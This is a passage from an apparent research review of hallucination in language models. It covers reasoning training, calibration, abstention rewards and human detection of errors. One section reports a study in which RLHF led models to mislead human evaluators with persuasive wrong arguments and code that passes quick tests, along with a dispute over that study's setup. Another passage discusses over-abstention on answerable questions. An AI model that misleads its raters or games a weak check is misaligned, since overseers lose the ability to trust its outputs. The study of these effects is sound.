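The experiment also only partly tests reinforcement learning, because in four of the six pairs the reasoning model was a smaller model trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, without large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. HaluEval makes a model choose one of two answers, so a greater willingness to guess can't explain its results. If reasoning models do worse there, false steps in their reasoning are the more likely cause.

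Li and Ng therefore score the reasoning itself during training. Another language model compares each sentence with reference material and gives it 1 point if the material supports it, −1 if the material contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training can then encourage true sentences and discourage false ones whether or not the final answer is right. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning in 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. If the result holds for larger models, the harm comes from a reward that ignores whether the reasoning is factual, and developers can keep the reasoning.

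Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench measures more directly how readily models answer, using 20 datasets that include questions with missing details, false assumptions or no possible answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reports that they found reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, including in subjects that the training had covered. That average comes from only two pairs of models, but it agrees with their stage-by-stage test of one openly published model, in which abstention fell after training with checkable rewards.

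OpenAI later ran AbstentionBench on its own models and reported recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Recall was 0.44 for o3 and 0.53 for gpt-5-thinking, a smaller improvement than the one on missing images. Even gpt-5-thinking answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. Recall does not measure excessive caution, since a model that declined every question would score 1.

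*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Song and colleagues, alongside AbstentionBench, as evidence that reasoning models struggle to recognize and decline unanswerable questions, and that this problem is less common in models without reasoning training.

The best-known contrary result is from Yao and colleagues. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, complete training pipelines reduced hallucination, while partial ones tended to increase it. A complete pipeline fine-tunes a model on written examples of reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, while a partial one has only one of those stages. This would explain some of Li and Ng's results, since their four imitation-trained models had only the fine-tuning stage.

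It doesn't explain all of them. DeepSeek-R1 went through both stages and still did worse than V3 in Li and Ng's tests, and Hu and colleagues treat the question as open. The choice of benchmark may be part of the reason. Wang, Yu and colleagues associate Li and Ng's work with tests such as TruthfulQA and Yao's with factual questions such as SimpleQA, and a model could improve at recalling facts while becoming easier to mislead with a popular misconception. (They also list what appears to be the same study by Yao among those that found more hallucination in reasoning models, so the surveys don't even agree on how to summarize it.)

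### Thinking for longer

Users and developers can also choose how long a model reasons before answering after it has been trained. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied this in 14 reasoning models without web access, using SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES. FRAMES questions require combining several facts.

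For some models, the researchers changed a reasoning-effort setting or a limit on reasoning length. For others, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it continue. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which abstained on more than 80% of questions when given it.

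More reasoning rarely improved accuracy. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but got almost the same number of answers right. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gained three to five percentage points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 improved clearly, but mostly because its smallest limits had cut it off before it finished.

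The rate of wrong answers changed much more. Between the shortest and longest reasoning on SimpleQA, it rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on R1's reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues then looked at the questions on which a model's answer became wrong or stopped being wrong as effort increased. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at lower effort. For Grok-3 mini, by contrast, 93.1% of the wrong answers that disappeared at higher effort became abstentions, and only 6.9% became right answers.

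The percentages are less surprising than they look. A new wrong answer can replace only an abstention or a right answer, and gpt-oss-20b was unlikely to change answers it already had right. If the number of right answers barely changes, any large increase in wrong answers must come from questions the model previously abstained on. But longer thinking made one model abstain less often and the other more often, so it doesn't always lead to guessing.

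The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how a model can become confident in a guess. When asked when someone had received an honor from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the model gave up at low effort. At high effort it first wrote "maybe in 2005", then referred to a CV and a list of fellows it could not consult, and finally wrote that it was fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this with confirmation bias in people. In the SimpleQA answers they examined, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort.

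One would expect some of that shift if the model reached its guess after a similar amount of text and then kept writing. The wrong answer also recurred more often in longer reasoning, which is consistent with the model justifying its first guess but doesn't prove that the repetition caused the confidence.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. A model without web access can use only what its parameters contain, and further processing can't add information about an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. This limits accuracy, but it doesn't show that a quick answer already reaches the limit. The researchers note that turning reasoning on can still be better than leaving it off, but that the benefit of extending it levels off.

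### When the prompt contains the answer

Reasoning should help most when a model has the necessary information and has to work something out from it. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three artificial settings: a simple grid world of rooms and objects, chess positions, and records of software work in a command-line terminal. A program has a complete record of the facts in each setting, so it can grade the answers without human or AI judges. The paper counts any answer that contradicts those facts as a hallucination, including mistakes that most people would call faulty reasoning.

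The table compares error rates with reasoning off and at the default medium setting. The chess results are for positions without deliberately misleading text.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, chess | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, chess | 60.9% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chess | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chess | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 13.6% | 5.9% |
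| Claude Sonnet 4.6, terminal | 20.8% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, grid | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, grid | 5.9% | 6.4% |

The chess questions ask, for example, whether a piece is defended or whether a hypothetical move would put a king in check. GPT-5.5 got almost half of them wrong without reasoning and about one in 350 wrong with it, so reasoning does not always produce more false statements.

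The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, since Liu and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens (short chunks of text) with reasoning and only 256 without it. A model that can't write down its working is at a disadvantage in chess. For GPT-5.5 on the terminal questions, turning reasoning on mattered much more than increasing it. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 94.9% when reasoning was first turned on, dipped slightly at medium effort, peaked at high effort and dropped a little at the highest setting.

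In the grid world, reasoning made both Claude models better at reporting the current state of the grid but worse at predicting what would happen next, such as where a fire or flood would spread. Opus's error rate on predictions rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate states. This is the same problem of false steps that Li and Ng describe, in questions where abstaining plays little role.

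The correct answer to about a fifth of the terminal questions was "cannot determine". These questions were the hardest for most models. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of them wrong, compared with less than 3% in every other category. It did worse on them at three of its four effort levels than it did with no reasoning. At the fourth, high effort, it got 84.3% correct, the best result of any setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved with deeper reasoning in every category, including this one.

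### Reasoning models in general, or some ways of training them

Reasoning models do not always hallucinate more. gpt-5-thinking gave fewer wrong answers than gpt-5-main on SimpleQA, and GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors in chess with reasoning than without it. Even o3, which prompted the debate, gave fewer wrong answers to short questions than GPT-4o.

The narrower claim that some training recipes make a model more willing to answer fits the evidence much better. It explains why gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini changed in opposite directions, and why abstention returned between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. AbstentionBench comes closest to showing the cause, because it followed one model through successive stages of training. We can only infer the cause for the leading commercial models, because their developers don't release versions that differ only in the reward.

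Willingness to answer can't explain every error, though. o3's false claims in long answers and the Claude models' bad predictions in the grid world seem instead to arise in the reasoning or the writing. Rewarding abstention might do little to prevent those errors. If a model guesses a birthday without taking any false steps, a reward that checks intermediate steps might not help much either. A developer who wants fewer wrong answers from a reasoning model probably has to address both kinds of error.

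## Whether tuned models still know when they do not know

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain on the right questions only if something in the model separates likely errors from likely correct answers. Tuning might leave that signal intact but stop it from affecting the reply. A developer could then fix the problem easily, with a different reward, a small extra program or a change of prompt. If tuning had destroyed the signal, better scoring alone would not restore it. A penalty would then make the model decline more questions, regardless of whether it could answer them.

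### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of correct answers. This invented example has 100 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 points |
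| 55% | 10 | 6 (60%) | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

A low calibration error isn't enough for good abstention. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

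The hypothetical model is overconfident, but its accuracy is higher in the bins where its confidence is higher. A developer could therefore treat its "95%" as 80%. No such conversion would help if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, so how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones is a better test than calibration error of whether tuning has hidden the signal or destroyed it.

### Internal probabilities before and after tuning

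*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that calibration improved with model size. In one of its methods, the researchers gave the model a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability it assigned to the word "true". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later documented that tuning made calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

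The same thing happens in newer open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It used the probability a model assigned to each letter, A to D, as the model's confidence in that option.

| | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
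|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 7 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 4 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 4 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 6 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 10 | 25 |

The tuned figures are for models in their usual chat format. The researchers also tested these models without it and found that tuning itself added 13 points to the average calibration error and the chat format another 3. Within each family, the larger tuned model was much better calibrated than the smaller one, so tuning, not scale, made calibration worse. But the table doesn't show whether the signal survived, because calibration error doesn't measure whether a model gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

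Multiple choice is also a special case, since a single letter gives the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested open questions by sampling many replies to each and grouping them by meaning. If seven out of ten replies to a question about the capital of France mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any style of reply.

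Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what pretraining rewards, much as Kalai and colleagues do in explaining why base models are calibrated. If a base model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its replies agree, it could predict its training text better by giving those replies slightly less probability. Pretraining can make this correction only if the model can estimate which answer it will give before it starts writing. The model often can't do this when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, and the base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step. The researchers have proved only some steps of this argument, but the experiments matched its predictions.

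Some of this loss of calibration is avoidable. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) fine-tuned several open models with training targets that gave the example answer slightly less than 100% probability. This reduced calibration error on MMLU with almost no loss of accuracy. The experiment covered tuning on written examples, so it doesn't show that the fix would work for RLHF.

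### Confidence stated in words

Most users never see a model's internal probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models this, and again found the tuned models worse calibrated than the base models. They also found what they call an ownership bias. Models stated confidence that was on average 18 percentage points higher when an answer was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. With a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points.

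Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, and required only rewording the prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the signal was merely hidden, because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, and three were always wrong. Anything that lowered all of an overconfident model's ratings would therefore have improved calibration.

Outsiders usually can't see the internal probabilities of commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from the confidence the models state. How well that confidence matches accuracy varies a lot between developers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. With buried evidence,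 GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of 123 answers, and about 22 of those were wrong. Only one of its other five answers was right. Five answers are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the model was more likely to be wrong when it stated lower confidence.

Models show a similar weakness on forecasting questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on questions from a prediction market. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 82% and their accuracy from 65% to 69%. Average confidence was only slightly lower on wrong predictions, ranging from 69% to 80%.

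Research mathematics gave a better result. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state its odds for each. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The odds had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that a conjecture it settled had higher odds than one it didn't in about 71% of pairs. That is far from perfect, but the model had already removed the easiest comparisons by choosing only conjectures it thought promising.

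Scale also appears to help here. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. The larger model scored better in every generation tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so not all of this difference reflects better self-assessment. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort and about 0.12 at its standard and high settings, so reasoning need not make the confidence a model reports afterwards less reliable. This is compatible with the findings of Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured agreement between sampled answers.

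*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the judgements of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence better than those of the previous generation did. A judgement that matches a model's stated confidence can still be wrong.

### What survives inside a tuned model

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* looks for the signal directly in ten tuned open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

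Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first word a score. The researchers took the highest score for a word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that would begin an abstention. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, and larger models generally did better within each family. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. On those questions it was often lower than on answerable ones, but not low enough to make the model abstain.

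The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Those that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favor abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. When the researchers moderately strengthened the components that favor abstaining, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but they also declined 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%.

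A small separate program did better by reading these components individually to decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the models themselves, and cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, these averages imply that it still let the models answer about a quarter of those, and that most of its benefit came from preventing unnecessary abstentions.

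The study gives good evidence that tuned models keep information they don't fully use, but it leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an incorrect birthday. Detecting that a passage lacks a fact may be much easier for a model than detecting a gap in its own knowledge.

A model can also fail to mention an error that it would otherwise correct. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then as part of a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10.0% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. Of the claims that a model corrected when they appeared alone, it left between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) uncorrected in a task.

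The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, so some corrections were missing because the models followed it. The researchers also tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, so the rates may overstate how often a single request would fail. Still, the models plainly had the knowledge, and a user who doesn't know that a claim is false has no reason to ask for a correction.

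To find out what had changed, Chen and colleagues examined one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model gave the false words about the same low probability in both settings. They take this as a sign that it still registered the error, but it only shows that the model processed the words similarly. Their intervention is more convincing. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a claim and when it went along with one, then added that difference to its internal states as it wrote. The correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2% without retraining.

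Neither kind of signal is likely to help with facts that changed after training, because a model's training text may strongly support an answer that is no longer true. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that leading chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

### Training a model to use the signal

The obvious fix, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, can train a model to decline every question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this the abstention trap. Early in training, many groups of sampled replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. The model therefore learns to abstain before it learns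 to find right answers, and once every reply is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

KARL changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one reply in the group is right, right answers earn 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers −1. In a first stage, half of the training questions use the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that the model keeps trying to answer. Gao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions:

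| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Compared with the untrained model, KARL gave 39 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and four more right ones. Compared with training for accuracy alone, it gave 27 fewer wrong answers but also about 14 fewer right ones, a substantial loss. The fixed reward would score higher than KARL if each wrong answer lost three points, the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold. KARL also helped on biomedical questions that weren't in the training data, where wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and right answers rose slightly.

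In one variant, the first stage used only the reward of 1 or 0, and the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage never brought abstention back, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model sometimes does. The internal signal may well have survived, but a developer would have had to reintroduce abstention another way, such as with written examples, before a better reward could have any effect.

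In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) add a step in which the model judges its own reasoning before giving a final answer. One reward depends on whether that judgement is right, and another favors abstaining only when none of 16 sampled replies is correct. They trained the models on GSM8K and also tested them on MATH, a harder problem set. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from Qwen2.5-7B's published accuracy and coverage (the share of questions it answers). "Judgement only" means training without the abstention reward.

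| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, base model | 79.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| GSM8K, judgement only | 85.2% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| GSM8K, REIN | 85.0% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| MATH, base model | 41.2% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| MATH, judgement only | 51.2% | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| MATH, REIN | 50.9% | 16.5% | 32.6% |

On MATH, the abstention reward reduced wrong answers by about 16 per 100 questions and right answers by less than one. Averaged over two models and four benchmarks, wrong final answers fell by a little under half, from about 35% to 19%. The paper's headline reduction of 58% to 72% applies to the share of wrong drafts that the model judged reliable, not to final answers.

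### Too much abstention

Huang and colleagues checked REIN's abstentions by sampling 64 more replies to each question. Depending on the benchmark, 17% to 22% of the abstentions were on questions that the model got right at least once. Many of these abstentions may have been sensible, since one correct reply in 64 is a poor reason to answer. However, increasing self-criticism to three rounds reduced correct answers on GSM8K from 85.0% to 77.9%.

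An older method, R-Tuning, did far worse in Gao and colleagues' comparison. It fine-tunes a model on examples in which "I don't know" replaces the answers the model was unsure of. After this training on NaturalQuestions, Llama 3.1 8B declined 87.8% of the questions on a multiple-choice science test. The share it answered correctly fell from 81.7% to 10.3%, so it was declining many questions that it could answer.

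Commercial models can also abstain often. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short descriptions of randomly chosen people, places, works and other subjects, with three specific facts in each description. GPT-5-mini declined 49.7% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%, while GPT-5 declined 10.1%. Robertson and colleagues regard these high rates as over-abstention but don't show that the models knew the answers. When GPT-5-mini did reply, it failed to describe the right subject 7.7% of the time, about as often as GPT-5 (8.2%). A smaller model that knows less should decline more, and GPT-5-mini may have declined roughly the right requests.

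### From small open models to the largest commercial ones

KARL and REIN used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the work on internal components mostly used models of similar size, so their exact figures probably don't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. Commercial models themselves differ so much in calibration and in how readily they correct false claims that an average from small models could not predict how a particular one behaves.

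The existence of a usable signal is more likely to carry over. The signal was stronger in larger models within the same family, and the program that reads the commit-abstain components also improved decisions in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview without giving fewer right ones. If Carbon had abstained at random, it would have lost many right answers too, so at least one large tuned model can evidently predict fairly well which expert questions it would get wrong.

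## Whether people miss more of the errors that remain

Gemini 4 Carbon gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Someone who missed a fifth of the older model's errors would have to miss almost 90% of Carbon's before they missed more errors in total. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell less between o3 and GPT-5, so a rise in readers' miss rate from 40% to 46% would have been enough to cancel that improvement.

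The miss rate, the share of errors that readers fail to notice, could rise because newer models present the same mistakes more convincingly. It could also rise because newer models stop making the obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to spot on average. Only the first change leaves readers worse off, so a higher miss rate alone doesn't show that people are in more danger.

### What training on approval rewards

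The raters in RLHF sometimes approve of wrong answers. Suppose a model is right on a share *p* of questions, and raters approve right answers with probability *a* and wrong answers with probability *m*. The share of answers they approve is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *m*.

Training can increase the approval rate by making the model right more often or by making its wrong answers more acceptable. In an invented example, a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones (*m*), or 60% overall. If training changes only the presentation and *m* rises to 65%, overall approval rises to 72.5%. Without that change in *m*, accuracy would have to rise from 50% to about 81% to produce the same increase.

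Tuning can easily change how an answer sounds but can't easily supply a fact the model never learned. The reward for sounding right is also largest on hard questions, where *p* is low, and these are often the hardest for raters to check.

Readers' own accounts of how they spot errors add to the concern. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and 58% of those gave poor content quality as the main sign. A well-written wrong answer lacks that sign. (People can't report the hallucinations they never noticed, so the survey probably overstates how well this method works.)

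### An experiment before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF leads people to miss more errors even when no one intends it to. They trained two small open models (7 billion parameters each) with RLHF and asked people to judge output from before and after the training.

One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. It had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, where a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

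For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. Instead, they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, slightly below the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

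The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases. The researchers had removed applicants who performed poorly or carelessly in a training round, and paid more for correct judgements. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

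| | Reading, reward from task judgements | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the language model was trained with the first reward model, evaluators were wrong about its answers more than half the time.

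Laziness doesn't explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds on average, against 540). The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, making more mistakes on the output produced after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only from questions that both versions of a model got wrong. Questions in the reading task had only two options, so both versions had chosen the same wrong answer and differed only in how they argued for it. The miss rate on that task therefore can't have risen because easy mistakes disappeared.

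The programming result is harder to interpret, because two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different bugs. After RLHF, the programs had fewer of the common faults that evaluators looked for first, were harder to read, and more often passed the evaluators' quick tests. Some of the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% may therefore reflect a change in the kind of bug. On the reading task, the arguments written after RLHF were generally more consistent and seemed better supported, even when the support was false.

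The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of approval and had people judge the answers to 160 of the same questions. Accuracy rose, and the miss rate rose much less than it had under the other rewards. This suggests that the problem comes from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Training on mathematics or code with checkable answers may therefore carry less of this risk, provided the check is thorough, since a check of only two easy tests had much the same effect as human approval.

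### A dispute about the setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect may come from serious bugs in the training code. During training on the reading task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. In most cases the model could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, without any of the story. When they reran the training, the resulting models chose the same letter in about 98% of their answers, whatever the question.

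They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model that could read them, and step-by-step reasoning before each answer. This time accuracy rose with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the new model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore made a large difference but did not fully explain the earlier result. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit and lost their endings, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if faults in the setup explained most of that result.

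The original researchers replied that many training systems shorten texts. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human raters who don't have time to check a long source. Their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the setup as standard practice, so readers had no reason to expect either one.

I think the human results are still informative about a narrower question. The people who judged the arguments had the whole passage, and they accepted more of the same wrong answers after training. A reward from a program that had no access to the evidence caused the change. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when the rater can't check the evidence, which is the situation the argument about approval concerns. It doesn't show how often commercial training creates that situation or how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues accept that training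 on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products tuned on feedback from users. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would also have missed more errors after the corrected training.

### When the obvious errors disappear

People can miss a larger share of errors even when individual errors look no different. In this invented example, an earlier and a later model answer the same questions, and people miss 10% of blatant errors and 60% of subtle ones, whichever model made them.

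| | Errors, earlier model | Missed | Errors, later model | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 15 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Subtle | 5 | 3.0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| All | 20 | 4.5 (22.5%) | 7 | 2.7 (38.6%) |

The share of errors that people miss rises from 22.5% to 38.6%, but the number of undetected errors falls from 4.5 to 2.7. The rise in the miss rate is a selection effect, because the later model makes far fewer blatant errors but almost as many subtle ones. Web search had a similar effect on GPT-5.2 in HalluHard, where it removed most of the invented references but left many citations of real sources that didn't support the claim.

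Persuasion alone couldn't reverse the improvement in this example. Even if people missed all four subtle errors, only 4.3 errors would get through in total. But people may also check less carefully after a long run of correct answers. If they missed half of the blatant errors and three quarters of the subtle ones, 4.5 errors would get through, as many as before.

Zhou and colleagues' 2024 checking study can't tell these possibilities apart, because its published results don't compare models.

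### What readers learn from an explanation

A reader who doesn't know the subject can judge an answer only by the model's words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much people can tell from those words. They asked 301 people in the United States to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right.

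GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Each participant judged 40 answers. For trivia, the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates scored 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59, only slightly better than chance, so very little of the information in the models' confidence reached them. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

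Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how much uncertainty they expressed. People trusted answers less when the explanation included phrases such as "I am not sure". They trusted longer explanations more, though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence, a difference that could be noise.

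Extra length therefore raises trust in right and wrong answers alike. If people accept an answer whenever their confidence passes some level, longer explanations will make them miss a larger share of the model's errors, even if the errors stay the same. This matters for tuning because raters tend to like long answers. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on users' upvotes from a question-and-answer website produced longer replies of lower quality.

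Steyvers and colleagues also tested a remedy, using the judgements they had already collected. They kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In these cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they didn't answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them because they mostly couldn't find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

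GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are old models, so these figures don't show how well readers judge today's explanations. The experiment also measured what people could tell by reading alone, and someone who searches the web or knows the subject should do better.

### Doctors and sourced advice

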